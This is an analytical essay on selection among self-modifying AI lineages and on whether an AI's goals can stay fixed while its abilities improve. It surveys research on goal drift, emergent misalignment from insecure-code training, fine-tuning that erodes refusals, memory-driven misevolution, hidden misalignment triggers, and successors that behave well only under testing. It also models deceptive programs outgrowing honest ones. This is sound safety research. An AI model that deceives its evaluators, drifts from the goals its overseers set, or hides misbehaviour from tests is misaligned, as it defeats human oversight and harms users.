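A program's lineage exponent is the average factor by which its whole line of descent grows per generation in the long run. If one program has Z(s) descendants after s generations, the exponent is the value that

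Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s increases.

Suppose program A and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. Program B has fitness 1.2, but its successors improve to 1.4, 1.6 and then 1.8, where they stay. After three generations, B's line is a fifth smaller than A's. It overtakes A's line in the fifth generation and is about 18 times as large after 20. A's exponent is 1.5 and B's is 1.8, so B's line lasts and A's share shrinks towards zero.

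A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. A redesign can therefore preserve or damage a line's long-run prospects, but not improve them. In one example, the first program has fitness 1. Half of its offspring have fitness 1.5 and half have 0.5, and the size of the change halves with each generation, so the grandchildren have 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 or 0.25. A branch that improves every time approaches 2. A branch that got worse in the first generation can never rise above 1, even if it improves every time afterwards. Every branch that has ever taken a step down eventually loses its share of the population.

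This resembles the indirect selection that favours mutators, since a program's skill at design, like a broken repair gene, is beneficial only through its successors. But the exponent depends on losses as well as gains, so a program that produces many random successors has a high exponent only if the good ones make up for the bad ones.

The model also leaves out chance. It tracks shares of an unlimited population, so a line can shrink to a billionth of the total and still recover. In a small population, a line can die out by chance. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with groups of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each one received. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with an altered copy of a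 profitable agent's prompt replaced it. In a market that charged agents for each token they produced, 8 of 10 runs ended after 25 rounds with only one founder's descendants. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, no run ended that way, but chance alone still eliminated two-thirds of the lines, leaving an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders with descendants.

### Does present fitness predict who lasts?

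Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* contains a case like that of programs A and B. Researchers revived a frozen sample of one population and compared four of its clones. Two carried mutations that would later take over the population, yet they were significantly less fit than the two whose mutations would die out. The researchers then restarted evolution many times from these clones. The results suggest that the eventual winners prevailed because they had more potential to adapt further.

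Self-modifying coding agents show a similar mismatch. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well the measure guiding each search predicted the best score among an agent's descendants in finished searches. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's own test score, which had a correlation of only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent together with its descendants, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63.

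That method's task is easier because it uses data from some of the descendants, although Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best one when they checked the prediction. The practical gain was smaller. Their best agent solved 56.7% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. Their system used less than half the processor time, partly because it ran tests and redesigns in parallel.

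Present fitness predicts the outcome much better when competitors differ widely at the start. Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, grew more than 300 yeast strains together for up to about 720 generations. Every strain that lasted had been among the fittest 5% in its growth medium at the start. Within that group, the winner sometimes varied between replicates, and new mutations seem to have decided some of the contests. The lineage exponent describes the very long run, but over a few hundred generations a strain that starts far behind may die out before it can improve.

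### The locking condition and the proof

The main result depends on a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. The locked copy and all its descendants have the same fitness as the original program. If η is 0.1, at least a tenth of each program's offspring are locked copies.

Suppose also that fitness has a finite ceiling that no program on the tree exceeds. Then the population's average fitness approaches the ceiling, and the share of locked copies approaches 100%.

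The proof compares growth rates. If the fitness ceiling is 2 and η = 0.1, some program on the tree has a fitness above 1.9, and once it has produced locked copies, they multiply by more than 1.9 every generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less cannot grow that fast. Unlocked programs above 1.9 might have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 1.8. The locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 therefore outgrow everything else. The same argument works for any threshold just below the ceiling, such as 1.99.

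A weaker condition does not guarantee this. If each program has at least probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, but that successor need not be locked, average fitness can fluctuate forever. The only guarantee is that long-run growth will not fall below η times the ceiling, or 0.2 in this example.

### What happens at a ceiling

Part of the result follows from the definition of locking, because unlocked programs produce locked ones but never the reverse. If every program had fitness 2 and redesign did no harm, then with η = 0.01 the unlocked share would still shrink by 1% per generation, to less than 1% of the population after 500 generations. Locked programs would take over even though varying was not a disadvantage.

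Varying becomes a disadvantage when redesigns fail. Suppose two separate lines have both reached a ceiling of 2. One is locked and doubles every generation. The other keeps redesigning itself and loses 10% of its offspring to failed designs, so it grows by 1.8. After 20 generations, the locked line has grown larger than the other by a factor of

(2/1.8)^20 ≈ 8.2.

The lost tenth is the equivalent of a mutation load, and at the ceiling there are no improvements left to make up for it.

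Below the ceiling, redesign can still be worthwhile. If one line locks at a fitness of 1.5 while the other goes on to reach 2, the second line gains 20% per generation on the first even after its losses, and after 20 generations it is 38 times as large. With a 10% failure rate the break-even point is 1.8. In general, a line that loses a share ℓ of its offspring can outgrow locked copies of fitness c only if it can reach a fitness above

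c / (1 − ℓ).

Population genetics has a similar result, called the reduction principle, in which the lowest possible mutation rate is the only one that no other rate can displace. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, this holds for large, randomly mating populations at equilibrium in a constant environment.

### Locked copies with unlocked ancestors

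The takeover by locked copies is not a reason to lock early. In the model's Example 6.9, the fitness of a single unlocked line rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. (A fitness below 1 means that the population shrinks, but the model compares only shares of the population.) A fraction η of the offspring of each program in this line are locked copies, and the rest are the next, improved version.

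With η = 0.1, fewer than one program in 1,000 is still unlocked by generation 100. Among the locked copies, slightly better ones that the unlocked line produced later gradually replace older ones. At generation 100, the most common locked copies date from about generation 26. At generation 1,000 they date from about generation 92, and at generation 10,000 from about generation 300.

More than 99% of the programs alive at generation 1,000 descend from the version the unlocked line had reached by generation 50. Almost all the programs alive at that point are exact copies, but they owe their success to ancestors that kept changing. A lineage that had locked completely at generation 10 would have almost disappeared by then.

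### What happens without a ceiling

If fitness can rise without limit, locked copies need not take over. In Example 6.11, an unlocked line improves extremely fast, but most of its redesigns fail. Suppose that 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 10% are the next version and 80% do not work, and that each version is 100 times as fit as the last. After a while, about 79% of all programs do not work, 10% are new locked copies and 10% are the newest version. Older locked copies make up only about 1%, because each new version overtakes them almost at once. Average fitness keeps reaching new highs even though most programs do not work. No one has yet proved whether average fitness can also keep falling back to low values when fitness has no ceiling.

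No real agent improves a hundredfold with every version, but unlocked programs can also persist when improvement is slower. Suppose no redesign fails, a tenth of all offspring are locked and each version is 5% fitter than the last. The unlocked share then settles at about half, and more than 90% of the locked copies date from the last ten generations. If each version is only 1% fitter, the unlocked share settles at about 20%, and it falls towards zero as the improvement per version shrinks towards zero.

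The speed of improvement therefore matters, as well as whether there is a ceiling. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015) tracks the fitness of Lenski's *E. coli* over 60,000 generations in a constant environment. A curve with no upper limit fits the data better than one with a ceiling. But the gains keep getting smaller, and in the model a line whose gains shrink this way eventually loses to its own locked copies.

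For AI agents, the corresponding question is how much better the next version can still be than existing agents. Market size and chip supply limit all agents together, so they don't by themselves remove a better version's advantage.

### When exact copies win too early

Exact copies can also win while large improvements remain possible. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. They found that fitness after about 15,000 generations was highest at a rate of about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. They then had programs with that rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs drove the mutating ones extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40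 generations, although this ended all further adaptation.

The mutating programs presumably had the higher lineage exponent. In the model, they would have recovered from a tiny share, but in a finite population they died out before finding enough improvements.

The outcome depended on how long improvements took to find. In Avida, a program often has to get worse before it can get better, and Clune and colleagues built a simpler version that let them control the size of this dip. Populations evolved mutation rates close to the best long-term rate when there was no dip or a narrow one, but far below it when the dip was wide. In one set of contests across a dip, programs with the best long-term rate beat programs that mutated a quarter as often in 149 of 250 runs. When one of the faster-mutating programs started on the far side of the dip, so that the improvement was available at once, the faster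 mutators won 242 runs.

An AI that can plan several changes together could cross many such dips in one step. AI lineages that redesign themselves with foresight are therefore less likely than Avida's programs to lose to exact copies before they improve, though lineages that change at random would face the same danger.

### Which programs the copies preserve

The locked copies that take over are copies of the fittest programs, which may not be the programs people want. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. Under η-locking with a ceiling, both parts approach their maximum.

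If capability can contribute up to 1.5 to fitness and deception up to 0.5, a locked program that is fully capable and honest multiplies by 1.5 each generation, while an equally capable but fully deceptive one multiplies by 2. If the two start in equal numbers, deceptive copies outnumber honest ones by about 300 to 1 after 20 generations, and exact copying then preserves the deception. If automated tests rather than human judgement determined fitness, deceiving people would bring no reward, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

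Pilgrim and colleagues observed a milder version of this mismatch. In the market that charged for tokens, the agents' accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Agents that wrote less also worked out fewer steps, so selection for short answers made the arithmetic worse.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, which assumes that its surroundings never change enough to affect it. In the earlier example of two lines at the ceiling, the locked line was about eight times as large as the other. If new conditions cut the locked line's growth factor from 2 to 1.6 per generation, while the other line redesigned itself and kept growing by a factor of 1.8, the locked line would lose its lead in about 18 generations.

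Repeated change can select for the ability to vary. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to alternate between two ecological states. In one lineage, a regulatory gene evolved a short DNA repeat that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch.

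The programs in the model also cannot communicate, form coalitions, or change how they design successors when a competitor gets ahead. Nor can they merge with other lineages or reuse parts of earlier systems. A real company could run exact copies of its agent for a year, then adopt a rival's improvement in the next version. Such a lineage would avoid most of the failed redesigns without falling far behind, but the model cannot represent it because its lineages split and never recombine.

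Locking freezes an agent's abilities as well as its goals, so only agents that have stopped changing altogether take over at a ceiling. Without a ceiling, the unlocked line survives because its fitness keeps rising, but the model does not specify whether that requires new goals or only new abilities. An agent that fixed its goals but kept improving its abilities would count as unlocked. "Can an AI's abilities change while its goals stay fixed?" examines whether such an agent is possible.

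## Can an AI's abilities change while its goals stay fixed?

The argument from mutators is much weaker if developers can update an AI's abilities without changing its goals. A faithful agent could then adopt any skill that a variable agent finds and keep its own goals. Varying its goals would help an agent only if the new goals were useful in themselves (see "Would changed goals help an AI compete?"). If abilities and goals can't be separated, every new skill risks changing the agent's goals, and an agent that refuses that risk falls behind, as a locked copy does.

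Traits can be inseparable because the same gene affects them, which biologists call pleiotropy. For example, the mutations that make bacteria resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin alter the enzyme that reads all their genes, so many of these mutations also slow growth. Recombination can separate linked genes but not two effects of the same mutation. A later mutation can sometimes compensate for the slower growth without removing the resistance.

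An AI developer could try to keep an AI's goals fixed by storing a statement of the goals apart from the rest of the system, by training in ways that change only abilities, or by checking each successor against the original and rejecting any whose goals have changed. The evidence on all three methods comes mostly from how models behave, because no one can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

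### Storing goals separately

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI as capable as people would make it possible to preserve complicated goals for millions of years. The argument begins with storage. Hardware occasionally changes a stored bit by accident, and digital error correction detects and reverses the change. The simplest version keeps several copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong bit, a vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Majority voting also protects calculations if several machines run each step and pass on the most common result. Keeping copies in distant places protects against fires and earthquakes.

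A perfectly preserved sentence still doesn't settle what its writers would have said about cases they never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing whole minds, such as an AI that has spent a long time learning what its makers meant. When a hard case arises, an institution starts a fresh copy and asks it. The copy has had no time to drift, but it has to learn about the case before judging it, and what it learns might sway it. To guard against this, the institution could brief several copies differently and compare their answers.

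A working agent has to keep learning about the world, so it can't stay as it was when it started. If its goals were stored in one place, for instance as an explicit formula, it could learn everything else without changing them. Finnveden has called such a store a "values-file" and pointed out that it would be straightforward to preserve the goals by keeping enough copies of the file, with error correction. But people seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the Forethought report acknowledges that AI may do the same. In that case, learning a new way to handle problems could change what the agent values.

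An agent's goals can change even if they are kept in a separate file, because the file states them in terms of concepts that the agent keeps revising. Suppose a coding agent's file states the goal of writing software that does what its users ask. At first its users are people. Later, most of its requests come from other programs, and it starts to count those programs as users. It then works mostly for programs, even though the file hasn't changed.

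### Agents with a written goal

The closest thing today's agents have to a values-file is the system prompt, which states the goal and which the agent can reread at every step. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent moves away from that stated goal during a long run.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure goal drift. For example, an agent is told to maximise a fund's profits, while news stories and stakeholder emails push it towards cutting carbon emissions instead. Drift is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When the system prompt only stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt lowered the scores significantly, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

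Models improved quickly on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it on seven newer models and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Some of them, including Qwen3-235B, continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In another test, they replaced the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, because their record of past actions outweighed the written one.

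Values from training can also outweigh an agent's written instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents whose system prompts set constraints that conflicted with privacy or security. The agents broke those constraints more and more often when comments in their surroundings appealed to privacy or security. People may want agents to do this in some cases, but it means the written instructions were only one of the things steering them.

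Drift of this kind ends with the run unless the agent's memory preserves it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent built on a large Qwen model accumulated strategies from earlier tasks in its memory, while its weights stayed the same. Its rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45%, and its rate of carrying them out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Deleting the memory would presumably restore the original behavior, but would also remove any useful strategies stored there.

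Stable wording is also poor evidence of stable conduct. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes models that repeatedly edited their own instructions. The wording of their core values survived, but the models often misjudged their own progress. A blind judge could not tell GPT-4o's changes from the versions they replaced at any of 20 sampled points in a run of 101 rounds, and it rated GPT-5.1's changes as worse more often than better.

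### When training one skill changes other conduct

The clearest case of something like pleiotropy in AI is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to give dangerous advice and say that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, up from none before training. The figure was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

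Betley and colleagues looked for a point in training where a model had the skill but not the misconduct. They tested a Qwen model every ten training steps. The skill appeared slightly earlier, but it kept improving as the misconduct grew, so stopping early would have lost some of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules. Among the strong runs, they found none in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

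Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The models seem to have learned from the apparent intent behind the answers. Writing insecure code without warning the user is already a small betrayal, so the models were learning bad conduct along with a skill. This makes the result less worrying for faithful agents than it first looks.

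A larger experiment supports this reading. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination. If a model's rate of misconduct goes from r to r′, they record the change as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for getting worse that the training used up. A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the models ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. For 12 of the datasets they also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, and its conduct hardly changed.

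The training method altered the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, so it may have affected this model less than the others. That could explain the near-zero result. Even so, the differences between models are evidence against the claim that a new skill and a change in conduct always occur together.

Other work finds the effect predictable and rather fragile. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that small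 features of the data had large effects. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from a difference in answer length.

So a developer can partly predict which conduct a round of training will disturb.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety behaviour even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused every harmful request on a standard test. After full fine-tuning on 100 everyday questions and answers, the model complied with 85.7% of those requests.

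Refusing is more a habit than a goal, and losing it is different from acquiring new goals. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misconduct of the insecure-code models. Guo and colleagues found that the knowledge behind the refusals was intact. Copying the activity of the final layer from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its lean towards refusing. Training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. This repair resembles the second mutation that restores growth in a resistant bacterium.

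The training behind the worst figure was not much of an upgrade either. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66% to 52%, and few developers would release such a version. A gentler method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, is a better guide to what a competitive developer would do:

| Model and method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Harmful compliance after 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
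|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 66.5% | 52.5% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 66.5% | 67.5% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 74.0% | 74.1% | 0.1% | 21.2% |

The MMLU scores are based on 100 examples, and none of the models complied with harmful requests at the start. The protection weakens as training continues, so small updates that each look safe could add up to a large change.

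### Training that keeps the side effect out

Several methods try to teach a model a skill without its side effects. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to the training data that accounts for the unwanted behaviour. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were both capitalised and in Spanish, but wanted it to learn only the capitals. The instruction said that the model always speaks Spanish. Because this already accounted for the Spanish, training put little pressure on the model to make Spanish a general habit. When prompted without the instruction, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals.

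They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models learned each narrow behaviour and kept it when the instruction was removed, but the broad misconduct almost disappeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports a similar result in a toy setting. A model kept nearly all of the playfulness it was meant to learn but picked up almost none of the brevity that came with it.

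Another approach works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so the weights don't have to shift toward that trait. Developers can also steer a model after training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty with a vector taken from the original model cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

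*RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal structure that produces a model's refusals while the model trains on school mathematics. Standard training on the same problems substantially weakened refusals, but the protected models kept most of them and remained competitive at the mathematics.

None of these methods cleanly separates abilities from goals. When Li and colleagues removed the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model misbehaved more. A developer who assumes that a single direction is responsible for bad goals may therefore make the model's behavior worse.

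Some remedies also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the coding data, the rate was 25%. Models trained on up to 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code showed the same pattern. Inoculated models did too, and an instruction resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misaligned answers even if it meant the opposite. The rates were lower when the training data came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how leading companies use inoculation.

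### Checking successors against the original

Where training can't keep goals fixed, a developer can reject the versions in which they changed. Suppose an agent goes through 1,000 updates to its abilities, and each has a 0.1% chance of altering its goals. If the chances are independent, the goals survive all the updates with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If each update has a risk p of changing the AI's goals, the probability that they stay the same through n updates is (1 − p)^n. If a check catches a share c of the altered versions and the developer replaces them, the risk per update falls to about p(1 − c).

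| Share of altered versions caught | Goals survive 1,000 updates | Goals survive 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that an AI must prove its changes to itself correct, because a billion unproven changes in a row are guaranteed to include a failure. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are feasible for systems that learn the way today's do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that existing formal results cover idealised agents.

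But the calculation assumes that a missed change is permanent, and a developer who stores earlier versions can restore one. Suppose no one checks individual updates, but an audit after every hundredth update catches any change in goals. Each block of 100 updates has about a 90% chance of leaving the goals unchanged. If the audit finds a change, the developer restores the last version that passed and repeats the block. Completing ten blocks takes about 11 attempts on average, and the original goals survive.

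Whether a test detects gradual change also depends on which earlier version the new one is compared with. Suppose a test measures how far an agent's conduct has moved and raises an alarm at 1 point, and each update moves it by 0.1 points in the same direction. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, the alarm will never go off, even though the agent will have moved 100 points after 1,000 updates. Comparing each version with the stored original would set off the alarm at the tenth update. The reference minds that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose are useful because they allow this comparison.

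The weak point is changes that no available test detects. If a tenth of altered versions misbehave only in situations that no one thinks to test, extra tests of the usual kind can't raise the chance of survival over 1,000 updates above 90%. The misbehavior of the models in *Conditional misalignment* went undetected until the researchers guessed the right cue. Broad scores can also miss changes. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code or on one set of wrong mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers, averaged over their models, on the eight questions that most studies use. Yet the models trained on that code discriminated more, and those trained on the mathematics deceived more.

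Inspecting the training data cannot replace testing the model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the journal version of *Subliminal Learning*, reports that misalignment and other traits can pass to a student model through filtered sequences of numbers.

Checks are also harder to trust when the successor is more capable than whoever tests it, because it might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The Forethought report suggests making each version only slightly more capable than its testers and giving the testers more computing power. If an AI redesigns the procedure that produces and approves its successors, earlier assurances no longer hold and someone has to check the new procedure as well.

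### Does checking put faithful agents at a disadvantage?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly consider an institution that already dominates the world and can prevent others from using rival AI. They say explicitly that its AI would not have to compete with less carefully controlled systems, so the institution can use slow and wasteful methods. Their case for stable goals therefore does not show that a faithful agent could take the same care and stay competitive in a market.

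Basic behavioural checks are cheap. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items and drew ten answers for each open-ended one, which makes at most about 32,000 answers per model. At a hypothetical one cent to produce and grade each answer, the whole test costs $320. Repeating it in 1,000 contexts to look for hidden triggers like the Python format would cost $320,000, which is still much less than the cost of training a leading model. Close study of a model's internal workings could cost far more. The Forethought report suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when there is some reason for suspicion.

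Delay may be the larger burden. Suppose a careless developer releases a new version every 10 weeks, each 5% better than the last, and a careful one takes an extra week per version for checks. The careless developer is one version ahead after 110 weeks and ten versions ahead after 1,100 weeks, or about 21 years, when its agent is about 63% better. But if the careful developer starts on the next version while the checks run, it stays only one week behind, a difference of about 0.5%. A failed check would then waste a week's work, but at a failure rate of 0.1% that would seldom happen.

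Careless developers also bear part of the expense. In Domingues and colleagues' study, fine-tuning made all eight models' answers less coherent on average, and two models lost more than five percentage points on tests of ability. Any developer who wants to keep customers has to check for such damage, and some of the same test runs can also measure conduct.

Wrongly rejected updates also add work. If a check rejects 5% of good updates, a developer has to make about 1,053 good ones to get 1,000 through. How strict the check has to be depends on how often updates alter goals, and that rate varied widely across the experiments. It was close to zero for good answers to the matched questions and very high for some harmful datasets.

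Tomasik notes that competing AIs may face pressure to improve quickly, even at the expense of reliable goal preservation. A developer who won by skipping checks on goal preservation would gain from the time and money saved. This differs from a mutator's advantage, because the gain would be just as large if the agent's goals never changed.

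## Would changed goals help an AI compete?

Premise 5 of the argument from mutators is that the variation that helps a lineage includes variation in goals. This premise holds only if there are cases where a new goal would help and a new tactic would not. Variable agents would win only if they also benefit from continuing to change.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and make their goals explicit. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained why they would also protect those goals. If an accident or a malicious suggestion turned an agent that loves books into one that burns them, the agent would work against everything it had wanted before. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent it, and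 the same is true for almost any other goal. This tendency to protect goals is usually called goal-content integrity.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own goals, or might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, gives an agent a competitive reason to change its goals. Suppose a rival can steal $3 million from an agent that cares only about money, and retaliation would cost the agent $5 million and the rival $10 million. Retaliating after a theft would only add to the agent's losses, so the rival expects none and steals. If the agent first makes itself value revenge at more than $5 million, and lets the rival verify this, the rival leaves it alone.

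A changed goal can help an agent compete. But the agent makes this change on purpose, because the change serves its old goals, and it only needs to do so once.

Goal-content integrity doesn't show that agents which guard their goals win. An agent whose goal is to give away its computing power has as much reason to guard its goal as any other agent, but would soon have no computing power left.

### Goals that hold a lineage back

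Imagine two coding agents that run their own businesses and grow by 20% a year if they reinvest everything they earn. One cares only about growth. The other also values composing music, and spends a fifth of its income on writing pieces that nobody buys, so it grows by 16%. If they start at the same size, the first is about 5 times as large as the second after 50 years and 30 times as large after 100. If the second agent's goals changed so that it no longer valued composing, it would stop falling further behind.

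The paper-clip makers in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* are in this situation, since the AI that loses its goal no longer uses resources to make paper clips. The essay compares a goal that people give an AI to a pencil balanced on its point, because the slightest disturbance will eventually tip the pencil over and it never stands up again by itself.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a similar process in space. Agents that want to use its resources for anything except copying themselves might gradually lose out to agents that only copy themselves. Other goals would then disappear, much as whales lost their feet.

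In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the winners of such a contest as "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent with any other use for the galaxy, even making paper clips, would not want to do that.

But a goal other than growth can sometimes help an agent compete. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all evolved under fierce competition, because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. Suppose two agents earn 3 each from an honest deal, a cheat earns 5 from an honest partner, and two cheats earn 1 each. If a cheated partner cheats back in every later deal, an agent earns more in the long run by staying honest, provided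 the chance of another deal is above 50%. Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only if agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade and remember how others have behaved.

Under those conditions, a lineage that drifted away from honesty would lose business. Millidge adds that when competition weakens and organisms drift, they mostly lose fitness, because most changes to a good solution make it worse. If the same is true of goals, changing them at random would give a lineage a load of harmful changes much like a mutator's.

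### Putting the goal off until later

A third agent might also want leisure, but only in a million years. Until then, its best plan is to reinvest everything, so it grows by 20% a year, as fast as the agent that cares only about growth. The second agent fell behind because it was impatient, so becoming patient would have helped it as much as losing its taste for music.

How patient an agent has to be depends on how fast it can grow. Suppose it values an hour of leisure next year at δ times an hour this year. If it can grow by a share g per year, giving up one hour now buys 1 + g hours next year, so it prefers to wait if

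δ · (1 + g) > 1.

At 20% growth, an agent waits if δ is above 0.83, but at 1% growth δ has to be above 0.99. As growth slows, more agents will therefore start spending on their goals, and competition could then begin to sort them by what they want. A commenter on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* points out that impatience can also hurt an agent that wants only power. If it prefers a 25% chance of ultimate power today to a 50% chance tomorrow, it may well lose to a patient agent that wants to make paper clips.

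Paul Christiano (2019) named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any plan an AI with alien goals could use to gain long-term influence, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and decide later what to do with the influence. The term comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it.

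Applied to a faithful agent, the assumption has four parts:

1. The agent can pursue its goal with resources or influence that it gains now and uses later.
2. The best plan for gaining them is the same whatever they are for.
3. The agent can find this plan, or recognise it when a rival uses it, and carry it out.
4. The agent still has its goal when the time comes to use what it has gained.

If all four hold, an agent's goals don't put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a hundred lineages of equal size compete and one of them gives up every goal except power. The other 99 can do whatever it does, so each lineage should end up with a hundredth of the resources on average.

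This makes competitive goals and good planning substitutes for each other. One agent may hoard computer chips because it values having them, and another because it will need them to make music. They behave the same way, so selection can't favour either. But an agent that acts on habit and looks only a short way ahead competes well only if it happens to value things that are useful now. Selection on goals should therefore be strongest among early, short-sighted AI agents and weaken as agents plan better. Learning weakens selection on inherited behaviour in the same way. The sooner good long-term planners appear, the fewer generations selection has in which to change what agents want.

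Planning can also replace the cooperative values that Millidge describes. A commenter on the talk objects that a strategically capable AI could cooperate whenever doing so benefits it, without valuing friendship, and stop as soon as the benefit ends. Millidge largely accepts this for AIs with enough computing power to work out each case. They wouldn't need fixed rules such as "thou shalt not steal", which people rely on because they can't do the calculation every time.

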